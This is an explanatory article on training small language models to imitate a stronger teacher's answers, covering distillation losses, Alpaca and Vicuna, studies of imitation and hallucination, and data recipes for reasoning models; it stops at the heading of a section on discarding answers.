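# Training a smaller language model on a stronger model's answers: methods, teacher choice, repetition and measured gains

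## How a smaller model is trained on a larger model's answers

A developer can improve a small language model by sending questions to a stronger one, saving the answers, and training the small model to reproduce them. The stronger model is called the teacher and the small one the student. This is a form of distillation, the general term for transferring ability from a teacher to a student. When the student is trained only on the teacher's written answers, the method is also called imitation fine-tuning. It became common in 2023, when developers began training open models to imitate ChatGPT, and developers of reasoning models now use it routinely.

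A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next in the text more probable.

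Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. If those texts are prompts with answers, the method is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

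### The procedure

In Meta's *Distillation* guide for its Llama models, the developer starts with a set of example prompts typical of the task. The developer doesn't need to supply answers, because the teacher model writes them. The developer then joins each prompt and its answer into one sequence, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

Before training, the developer masks the prompt so that only the answer's tokens count towards the error that training reduces. The model still receives the prompt as context. In Raschka's example, the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 50, so without masking, about 95% of the error terms would come from the prompt and the student would be trained mostly to reproduce users' questions. In *Lecture 2* of a 2026 course on post-training, Nathan Lambert says the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each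 step, is typically ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining, to keep the model from overfitting to a narrow set of texts.

The error itself is the same as in pretraining. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the teacher's answer. The loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, after the prompt and all the teacher's earlier tokens. Each term in the sum is the surprisal of one token. It is zero when the student was certain of the token and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

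In a simple example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Tanzania?", the teacher answers "It is Dodoma", and each word is one token. The student gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" 0.8 and "Dodoma" 0.1. For that last word, it gives 0.7 to "Dar" (for Dar es Salaam) and 0.2 to "Nairobi". The surprisals of the teacher's three words, using natural logarithms, are 0.693, 0.223 and 2.303, and the loss is their sum, 3.219.

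Now one training step. The student computes a raw score, called a logit, for every candidate token. It turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit turns out to be very simple: the student's probability for that token, minus 1 if it is the teacher's token and minus 0 if it is not. At the third position the slopes are −0.9 for "Dodoma", +0.7 for "Dar" and +0.2 for "Nairobi". Training moves each logit against its slope. With a step size of 1, the score of "Dodoma" rises by 0.9 while the other two fall by 0.7 and 0.2, and the new probabilities are 0.32, 0.46 and 0.22. ("Nairobi" gains a little although its score fell, since "Dar" fell further.) The same step at the first two positions, with all the alternatives to "It" and "is" lumped together, gives these figures:

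| Teacher's token | Probability before | Surprisal before | Probability after | Surprisal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.86 | 0.155 |
| Dodoma | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.32 | 1.125 |
| Whole answer | 0.04 | 3.219 | 0.20 | 1.593 |

The largest push falls on the token in the teacher's answer to which the student gave the lowest probability. Real training changes the parameters rather than changing the logits directly, and it does so in far smaller steps. All prompts share those parameters, so every example also shifts the student's answers to questions outside the training set. Training is meant to have this effect, but it can also cause unwanted changes.

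After many such steps over thousands of examples, the developer tests the student on questions it did not train on and compares the score with its score before training.

### Matching text and matching probabilities

The student in the example received only the word "Dodoma", but it could have learned more from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave "Dodoma" 0.85, "Dar" 0.12 and "Nairobi" 0.03, the student could also learn that Dar es Salaam is a more reasonable mistake than Nairobi. Training the student to match the whole set of probabilities is called logit distillation, which was the original meaning of "distillation".

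*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) trains a small model to match the probabilities a large model assigns to all possible answers, including the wrong ones. For example, an image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. These ratios between wrong answers reflect how the large model generalises. Because many of the probabilities are tiny, the method divides both models' logits by a number above 1, called the temperature, which flattens the distribution and gives the small values more influence on training. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities.

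The student was then trained without any examples of the digit 3. After a correction to one parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, having learned about them only from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits. In speech recognition, a model trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels reached 44.5% accuracy. A model trained on the same 3% with soft targets from a model that had seen all the data reached 57.0%, compared with 58.9% for training on the full data set.

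The text-only method comes from machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) first applied Hinton's idea at each word of a translation. They also wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences, but the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so summing over all of them is infeasible. They instead approximated the distribution with one sentence, the best the teacher found by beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences as it writes. To do this, they trained a teacher, had it translate the training set, and trained the student on those translations with the ordinary loss.

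On English to German, with a teacher of 221 million parameters and a student of 84 million, word-level matching raised the student's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.6 to 17.7. Sequence-level training, which used only the teacher's translations, raised it to 19.0, close to the teacher's own 19.5, even though the teacher gave each of those translations a probability of only about 1.3% on average. Kim and Rush argue that a small student does better to concentrate on the teacher's most likely output than to use its parameters to model the whole space of translations. Consistent with this, the student's probability for its own top output rose from 0.9% to 16.9%, while its probability for the human reference translations fell. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, still treats the word-level and sequence-level methods as the two main approaches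 of their kind.

Fine-tuning a chatbot on a teacher's answers is sequence-level distillation with one change: the developer usually samples the answers at random and does not search for the likeliest. The change makes the two kinds of distillation closer relatives than they look, as Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, of the same course, shows in a short derivation. Let q(y) be the teacher's probability for a whole answer y and p(y) the student's. Averaged over answers that the teacher samples, the fine-tuning loss is

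−Σ q(y) log p(y) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the teacher's entropy, which training the student cannot change. KL(q‖p) measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. With unlimited samples, training on text alone would therefore lead to the same result as training on the full probabilities. With one answer per prompt, the student sees only one sampled token at each position, whereas logit distillation would give it the teacher's probabilities.

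Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, compared logit distillation with training on the teacher's text. They used a teacher of 32 billion parameters and students of 1, 7 and 13 billion, and scored each student by the average fraction of the teacher's result that it reached on five tests. Logit distillation, using the teacher's top 100 logits at each position, gave scores of 0.70, 0.78 and 0.82. Training on the teacher's text gave 0.71, 0.79 and 0.85, so the extra information in the logits did not improve the results in this set-up. Students trained on the answers already in the data sets scored 0.69, 0.90 and 0.99, which means that using the teacher helped only the smallest student, and only slightly. For that student, generating the teacher's text also raised the energy used by the whole pipeline from 7.0 to 16.65 kilowatt-hours.

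### What an API returns

A student model can learn from ChatGPT or Claude almost only through their text, because companies sell access to these models through an API, an interface that takes prompts and sends back answers. According to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), the API hides the training data, the architecture and the next-token probabilities.

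An API may return only some of the teacher's token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an API that could return the log-probability of each token in an answer, plus those of up to five of the most likely alternatives. Bump.sh's *Create chat completion*, a 2025 copy of OpenAI's reference, gives a maximum of twenty, and OpenAI's current version notes that newer reasoning models may not support every parameter. Twenty tokens are a small part of a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026) calls distillation in the technical sense impossible through an API. That is correct for the full distribution, but a truncated version can work where a provider returns the top few probabilities. Token-by-token matching also needs a teacher and a student that split text into the same tokens, which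 models from different companies seldom do.

Providers may also withhold a model's reasoning trace, which is valuable training text. The trace is the long working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Anthropic returns at most a summary of it to API users, "never the raw chain of thought", along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Developers send the encrypted copy back with the next message so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning, but they cannot read it. Developers who want complete traces therefore tend to choose a teacher with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. Running the teacher themselves also gives them access to its probabilities.

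### Self-Instruct, Alpaca and Vicuna

The first imitators of ChatGPT followed a method published in December 2022, which used GPT-3 as both teacher and student. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 tasks by hand. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, six handwritten and two that it had generated earlier, and had it write new ones. They added a new instruction to the pool only if its wording did not overlap too closely with any instruction already there. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new tasks, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the resulting examples, with the prompt masked.

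An expert who checked 200 of the examples GPT-3 had generated for its own training judged only 54% to be valid in every part. Yet training on such examples raised GPT-3's score for overlap with reference answers on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with the 40.8 of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written examples. GPT-3 could hardly have learned new facts from its own output, so most of the gain must have come from learning what a reply to an instruction looks like.

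*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the same method, but with different models as teacher and student. The teacher was text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model that already followed instructions, and the student was LLaMA, a base model that Meta had just released to researchers. Two weeks later, LMSYS, a group from several universities, released *Vicuna* (2023). The group collected conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT, instead of generating data.

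| Recipe | Teacher | Student | Training text | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, December 2022 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples | about $600 for data, $338 for training |
| Alpaca, 13 March 2023 | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 examples | under $500 for data, under $100 for training |
| Vicuna, 30 March 2023 | ChatGPT | LLaMA 13B | about 70,000 conversations | about $300 for training |

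These sums were small because someone else had paid for the pretraining. According to LMSYS, pretraining the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a trillion tokens took 82,000 GPU-hours. Alpaca's fine-tuning took three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, which is about 1/3,400 of the pretraining time.

The people who built these models were impressed by the results. In a blind comparison, five of Alpaca's student authors preferred its answers 90 times and its teacher's 89 times. LMSYS announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on a test it called non-scientific. Taori and colleagues also published some of Alpaca's failures, such as wrongly naming Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital. They barred commercial use of the model, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models.

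The data sets have since grown about a thousandfold in tokens. Nathan Lambert estimates that Alpaca's 52,000 prompts had about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, an open reasoning data set from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Longer answers account for more of that growth than extra prompts do, with the average example growing from around 200 tokens to more than 8,000.

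### Measuring the gain

A student's score after training means little without its score before and the teacher's score on the same test. The three combine into one figure, the gap closed:

gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Suppose a student model answers 40% of a test's questions correctly before training and 55% afterwards, and its teacher answers 70%. The student gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so it closed half the gap. Lambert and Luccioni report the student's score as a fraction of the teacher's, which would be 79% in this example. This higher figure includes the 57% of the teacher's score that the student already had before training.

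The share of the gap closed can exceed 100%, and it becomes unstable when teacher and student start close together. Kim and Rush's results show both. With beam search, their student closed 1.4 of the 1.9 points separating it from the teacher, or 74%. When both models took the most likely word at each step, the student rose from 14.7 to 18.9, while the teacher scored 17.7, so the same pair of models gives 140%.

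The choice of test matters at least as much. Researchers who study imitation mostly use mathematics contests, science questions, programming tasks and preference votes. A program can check contest answers against a key and run the smaller model's code to see whether it works. Science questions are often multiple choice, and blind guessing among four options scores about 25%.

Preference votes record which of two answers a reader likes better, which can depend as much on a confident tone as on correct facts. Gudibande and colleagues paid about 70 crowd workers to compare their imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. Chatbot Arena collects anonymous votes from the public and converts them into ratings like those used in chess. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) used 42,000 votes.

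Contest scores have a different weakness, which is that they are based on few problems. A year of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is often used to test reasoning models, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A student model with an even chance of solving each problem would score outside the range of 13 to 17 correct answers (43% to 57%) more than a third of the time. Averaging over repeated attempts makes the score steadier, but 30 problems are still not a broad sample of mathematics.

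## What the first imitations of ChatGPT learned and failed to learn

After Alpaca and Vicuna, many people in the technology industry expected cheap copies to catch up with ChatGPT. In May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues tested this by building their own imitation models and evaluating them with human votes and benchmarks. Human voters rated the best models close to ChatGPT, but those models scored almost no better on the benchmarks than they had before imitation training.

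### The experiment

Gudibande and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT across its full range of uses. They collected text that ChatGPT's users had already made public: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research data set that pairs ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. From this collection they drew training sets of 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and they trained each student for one epoch, or one full pass over the data.

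The crowd workers who judged answers to the 255 test prompts did not know which came from ChatGPT and which from the student. Gudibande and colleagues left out programming prompts because the workers could not reliably check the answers. Their benchmarks were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions on topics Wikipedia covers) and HumanEval (small programming tasks).

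Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Adding more training text soon stopped raising these ratings, and it left benchmark scores flat or lowered them. Using a larger student model raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

### Why the raters were impressed

One test question asked how actor-critic methods, a family of machine learning algorithms, improve on an older algorithm, REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the student both gave an overview, listed differences and ended with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong, but a rater who did not know the subject could hardly have told them apart.

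Gudibande and colleagues measured this resemblance on several points of style. They also had ChatGPT answer the same prompts a second time, to see how closely it matched itself. If that second answer counts as the teacher's score, the gap closed in style comes out as follows:

| Point of style | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 80M | After 150M | ChatGPT's second answer | Gap closed at 150M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
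| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, in GPT-4's judgement | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

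After training on 20 million tokens, the student already sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT. Almost every training example has the same tone and layout, so the student trains on them tens of thousands of times, whereas a particular fact may come up only once.

The claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality rested on GPT-4's scores. LMSYS had GPT-4 write 80 questions and then score each answer in a pair out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, a ratio of 92%. This ratio overstates Vicuna's quality because GPT-4 gave fairly high marks even to bad answers. LLaMA 13B, Vicuna's base model, got 513 points out of 800, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to LLaMA's on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's total also depended on the other model in the pair. It was 704 beside Alpaca, 694 beside LLaMA and 638 beside ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better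 than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code.

Preference votes can even rank students in the opposite order to a test of ability. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve data sets. They had GPT-4 compare each student's answers with those of text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher, on 805 requests. A student trained on worked solutions averaging 53 tokens solved 40% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems but won 6% of the comparisons. A student trained on ShareGPT conversations, with answers averaging 358 tokens, solved 27% of the problems and won 70.5% of the comparisons. Across the students, the share of comparisons won rose with the number of distinct tokens in an answer.

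The crowd workers' votes reflected a real improvement. Unlike LLaMA, the imitation models stayed on task, which makes them far more useful to users. Gudibande and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the answers, and its ratings followed the same pattern.

### Broad and narrow imitation

Gudibande and colleagues also tried to imitate ChatGPT on a single task. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them, with answers of a few words. They trained students on these alone and compared them with students trained on the broad collection of conversations. ChatGPT's score on Natural Questions was 31.

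| Student | Before training | After broad data | Gap closed | After narrow data | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | −50% | 22 | 36% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | −45% | 27 | 64% |

The 13-billion-parameter model's deficit grew from 11 points to 16 after training on the broad data, but shrank from 11 to 4 after training on the narrow data. The narrow set was far smaller, so the amount of text cannot explain the difference.

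The format of the answers is part of the explanation. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, so a student model that has learned to reply in paragraphs can be marked wrong even when its reply contains the right answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between conversational training text and the benchmarks. They say in one place that the test prompt included three worked examples and in another that it included none. If it included none, LLaMA was tested before training without any example of the expected format, and learning that format would account for more of the gain from narrow data.

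Broad imitation also requires more new knowledge than imitation on a single task. The 6,000 short answers can have covered only a small part of the facts tested, so most of the 13-billion-parameter model's seven extra points probably came from facts it had already learned in pretraining. Some may have come from overlap with the test, if ChatGPT had seen Natural Questions in its own training. To match ChatGPT on every subject, the student would have to learn the facts it lacks, which are scattered across everything people might ask about. The largest broad training set had 150 million tokens, about 1/6,700 of the trillion tokens used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need a data set much closer in size to the pretraining text.

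### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

On this view, a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly makes that knowledge easier to draw out. Gudibande and colleagues also warned that training a student on facts it lacks could make it less truthful, an idea they took from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

According to The Decoder's report on the talk, Schulman compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of connected facts. If the training data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", and that fact is already in the graph, the student learns to answer from facts it has stored. But if the data include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the correct answer, "Solo", is not in the graph, the student learns to produce a plausible title whether or not it has stored the right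 one. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output, as in the Alpaca recipe, would hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) more often.

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made the same argument about imitating people. Let h be a fact that the teacher knows and the student does not. The student cannot condition on h, so the best it can do is to average over the possibilities, weighted by its own beliefs:

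P(y) = Σₕ P(h) P(y | h)

Sampling an answer y from this average is the same as drawing a value of h from the student's beliefs and then writing as if that value were certain. For example, a student might put 70% on Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, while its teacher always names capitals without hedging. If training gives the student the teacher's manner but not this fact, it will write "It is Dar es Salaam" seven times in ten, as flatly as the teacher would write the correct answer, "It is Dodoma", and with no sign that the answer is a guess.

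Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two possible outcomes of training a student on a fact it doesn't know. The student may memorise that question and answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg also noted that a student can make the opposite error and learn to decline questions that it could answer but the teacher could not. The argument applies only to questions that depend on the model's own knowledge, not to tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. Goldberg proposed reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own answers and gets a low score for false ones.

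When Goldberg's post appeared, the argument had little experimental support. One reader objected that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, models trained only with supervised fine-tuning made things up less than either the base models or the models that also had reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model.

### Controlled tests of the argument

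To test this directly, a researcher has to know which facts the student already has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts. They sorted the questions by how often the model got them right, then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets from each group. They tested each copy after 5 to 10 epochs, when its score on a separate set of questions had peaked, and again after 50 epochs, when it could reproduce every training answer.

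| Training facts | PaLM 2-S before training | Test accuracy at the peak | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Likeliest answer always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Likeliest answer correct under some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples correct | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never correct | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the unknown facts harmed its accuracy mostly after it had learned them. On test questions that PaLM 2-S had always answered correctly before fine-tuning, the copy trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the peak and 55.8% after 50 epochs. In training sets that mixed known and unknown facts, removing the unknown ones made almost no difference at the peak but helped a lot after 50 epochs.

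Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to these results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. Their effects are almost equal in size and opposite in sign. The same pattern held, more weakly, for types of question absent from training. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

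They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were known and half unknown, this raised peak accuracy from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the higher figure is measured only on the 58.7% of questions that the model still answered. Across all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong ones from 57% to about 22%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

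Gudibande and colleagues trained for a single epoch in their 2023 study, and in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment unknown facts did little harm until much later in training. Learned guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the drop from 20 to 15 on Natural Questions, and a change in the form of the answers is a better explanation. This is only an inference, because the two experiments used different models, data and learning rates.

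In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the newer open models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts.

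They then tested whether guessing was the cause. If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer without knowledge, any unknown fact should do the same harm. So they trained the model on invented facts about which country each made-up place was in. Some places had names combined from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million facts about realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million about codes lowered it by at most 4, though the model learned both sets completely.

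Kaplan and colleagues attribute the difference to interference. The model represents each place as a vector, a list of numbers. In their simplified account, learning a fact about place j shifts the model's answer about place h in proportion to the overlap between the two vectors. "Bergadena" has a vector close to those of real cities, so teaching the model that it is in Greece also shifts the model's answer about Milan towards Greece. With 10,000 facts and four levels of resemblance to real names, the loss rose with the overlap, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

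Training on ordinary imitation data caused less forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, and its accuracy on facts it had known fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. When they also penalised the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, accuracy rose to 85.2% instead, and GPT-style preference scores did not drop. Changing the training method can therefore prevent most of this forgetting.

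These experiments count facts that the student once knew and then got wrong. Schulman was at least as concerned with questions that the student could never answer, where the right response is to decline. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this concern on a real instruction data set with answers from human volunteers. They split each answer into claims and asked the student, the base version of Qwen 3 4B, several questions about each one. About 79% of the factual claims were classed as known. A stronger model then rewrote the answers to include only known claims, only unknown ones, or equal numbers of both. All three training sets had the same prompts and 302 examples of refusing to answer. Becker and colleagues then asked each trained student for biographies of 500 people.

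| Known share of the factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three students were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. This fits well with Schulman's account, in which lack of knowledge stops being a signal to decline when the training answers include facts the student lacks. The student trained on the half-known set did almost as badly as the one trained on the wholly unknown set, so removing only some of the unfamiliar claims may achieve little. Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on one model and one data set, and the three sets of answers differed somewhat in how many claims they contained.

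In the main comparison, ordinary fine-tuning produced biographies with 5,061 supported claims and about 9,000 unsupported ones. Training only on known claims cut the unsupported claims to about 2,000, but it also halved the supported ones and led the student to refuse 252 of the 500 requests.

Goldberg's proposed remedy has some support in the same work, which tested OLMo 3, an open model with published versions from successive stages of its training. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo refused 9 of the 500 biographies, and evidence supported 30.7% of its claims. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it refused 200, and evidence supported 45.7% of its claims. After reinforcement learning, it refused 229, and the supported share reached 51.8%. The number of supported claims also rose slightly, from 4,638 to 4,860, so the later stages did not make OLMo less informative, whereas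 the rewritten answers did make Qwen less informative.

### Which conclusions have lasted

*How Far Can Camels Go?* appeared within weeks of the 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues and contradicted part of it. The earlier study had found no gain from broad imitation on any of its benchmarks. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations and found gains on most of the benchmarks they used. They also trained it on a mixture of those conversations, human-written data sets and other answers from OpenAI's models.

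| Test | LLaMA 13B | After ShareGPT | After the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 14.5 | 27.0 | 40.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 39.3 | 40.4 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval, best of ten attempts | 28.6 | 34.1 | 35.9 |
| TyDi QA (questions in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 30.5 | 45.6 |

The disagreement over MMLU may come mostly from differences in the prompts. Wang, Ivison and colleagues included no examples, which puts a base model at a disadvantage, while Gudibande and colleagues included five. The gain in mathematics is harder to explain this way, because that prompt included eight worked examples, from which LLaMA could see what form of answer to give. Gudibande and colleagues did not test mathematics, so they could not have found this gain.

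The drop in the TyDi QA score supports the idea that chat data can change how a student answers without removing facts it has learned, because that test supplies a passage containing the answer and the student can answer without having learned the fact. The mixture reversed the drop, which settles whether developers could avoid such losses by mixing in other data, a question Gudibande and colleagues had left open.

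Their training text also had little step-by-step reasoning, which turned out to be the most important limit on the result. The worked solutions that raised LLaMA's mathematics score from 14.5 to 40.0 were short and human-written, and later developers got much larger gains from long reasoning traces. Many of these developers repeated the data for several epochs too. The study used only one epoch, so it could not assess the effect of repetition. Gudibande and colleagues also acknowledged that they had used simple methods to collect data and had not tried using the teacher to score the student's own answers.

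Their advice to invest in better base models has held up. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data mixture, average scores ranged from 22.2 for OPT, pretrained on 180 billion tokens, to 45.7 for LLaMA 2, pretrained on 2 trillion. LLaMA 2 beat the first LLaMA by 12 points in mathematics after identical fine-tuning. But a stronger base model also has more ability for imitation to bring out, so the failure of a 2023 student is weak evidence of how well the same method would work on a later one.

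Gudibande and colleagues claimed that only a better base model or an unwieldy amount of imitation data could close the gap to ChatGPT. Later experiments mostly support this claim for factual knowledge, since students learn new facts slowly from fine-tuning and often forget facts they already know. The claim was too broad for problem solving. A problem-solving method applies to many questions, so a student can learn it from far fewer examples than it would need to learn facts one by one.

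## Choosing the questions and keeping or discarding the answers

To teach a student to solve problems, the developer has to decide which questions to use, how many answers to collect for each, and whether to discard the wrong ones. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, tested these choices one at a time in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. Their project, OpenThoughts, builds open data sets for training reasoning models.

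In each experiment, Guha and colleagues built a set of 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on it. They averaged the student's scores on eight tests: three in mathematics, three in programming and two in science. DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, wrote the answers in most experiments. They ran the stages in order, separately for each subject, and usually used the best option from one stage in the next. They held back four more tests until the end, because choosing by test score so many times could favour data that suited only the first eight.

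Before training, the student averaged about 31 on those eight tests, so any lower result means that the training did harm.

### Which questions to ask

Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. The same teacher answered all the questions, so differences in the student's scores came from the questions. The student's average score ranged from 21.6 with the worst programming source, almost ten points below its starting score, to 38.8 with the best.

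Whether people or language models wrote the questions made little difference. Training on mathematics questions from a source written by a language model gave a score of 58.8 on the mathematics tests, compared with 58.5 for a source written by people. The best programming sources were competition problems and Code Golf, a forum game in which people try to write the shortest program for a task.

The next experiments mixed the top-ranked sources in equal shares, with the total still at 31,600:

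| Sources in the mix | Programming questions | Mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 39.9 | 37.6 |
| Best 2 | 41.3 | 34.3 |
| Best 4 | 38.6 | 34.7 |
| Best 8 | 37.0 | 35.8 |
| Best 16 | 36.4 | 33.8 |

Guha and colleagues concluded that quality matters more than variety. But every source they added ranked below the ones already in the mix, so the experiment shows only that variety did not make up for weaker questions. It did not test variety among equally good questions. The mathematics results are also uneven, with the best eight sources beating the best two.

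Choosing harder questions within a source helped more. For programming, keeping the questions GPT-4o-mini rated hardest raised the student's average to 43.0, against 39.7 for a random choice. For mathematics, keeping the questions that drew the longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini gave 41.9 against 35.2. In science the same method gave 35.9 against 33.8. Answer length is an unreliable sign of difficulty, though. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers used to select mathematics questions, the student's average fell to 6.8, perhaps because the longest answers came from broken questions rather than hard ones.

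### Several answers to one question

Good questions are scarce, but a teacher that samples its answers at random can write many different solutions to the same one. Guha and colleagues compared one, four and sixteen answers per question while keeping the total number of answers fixed, so sixteen answers meant far fewer questions. With exact duplicates removed, the average science score was 35.0 with one answer per question and 36.2 with sixteen, while programming scores were about the same. Mathematics scores were higher with one answer, at 41.7 against 40.1. They chose sixteen for all three subjects because it let them build a much larger set from the same questions.

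Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, went much further in replacing questions with repeated answers. They built one training set from 128 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and another from 4 answers to each of 16,000, keeping only the correct answers. Each of four student models reached almost the same average on five mathematics tests with either set. For a fixed number of examples, a developer can therefore replace many questions with more answers to each remaining question, with little loss in test scores, at least in mathematics.

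### Discarding answers

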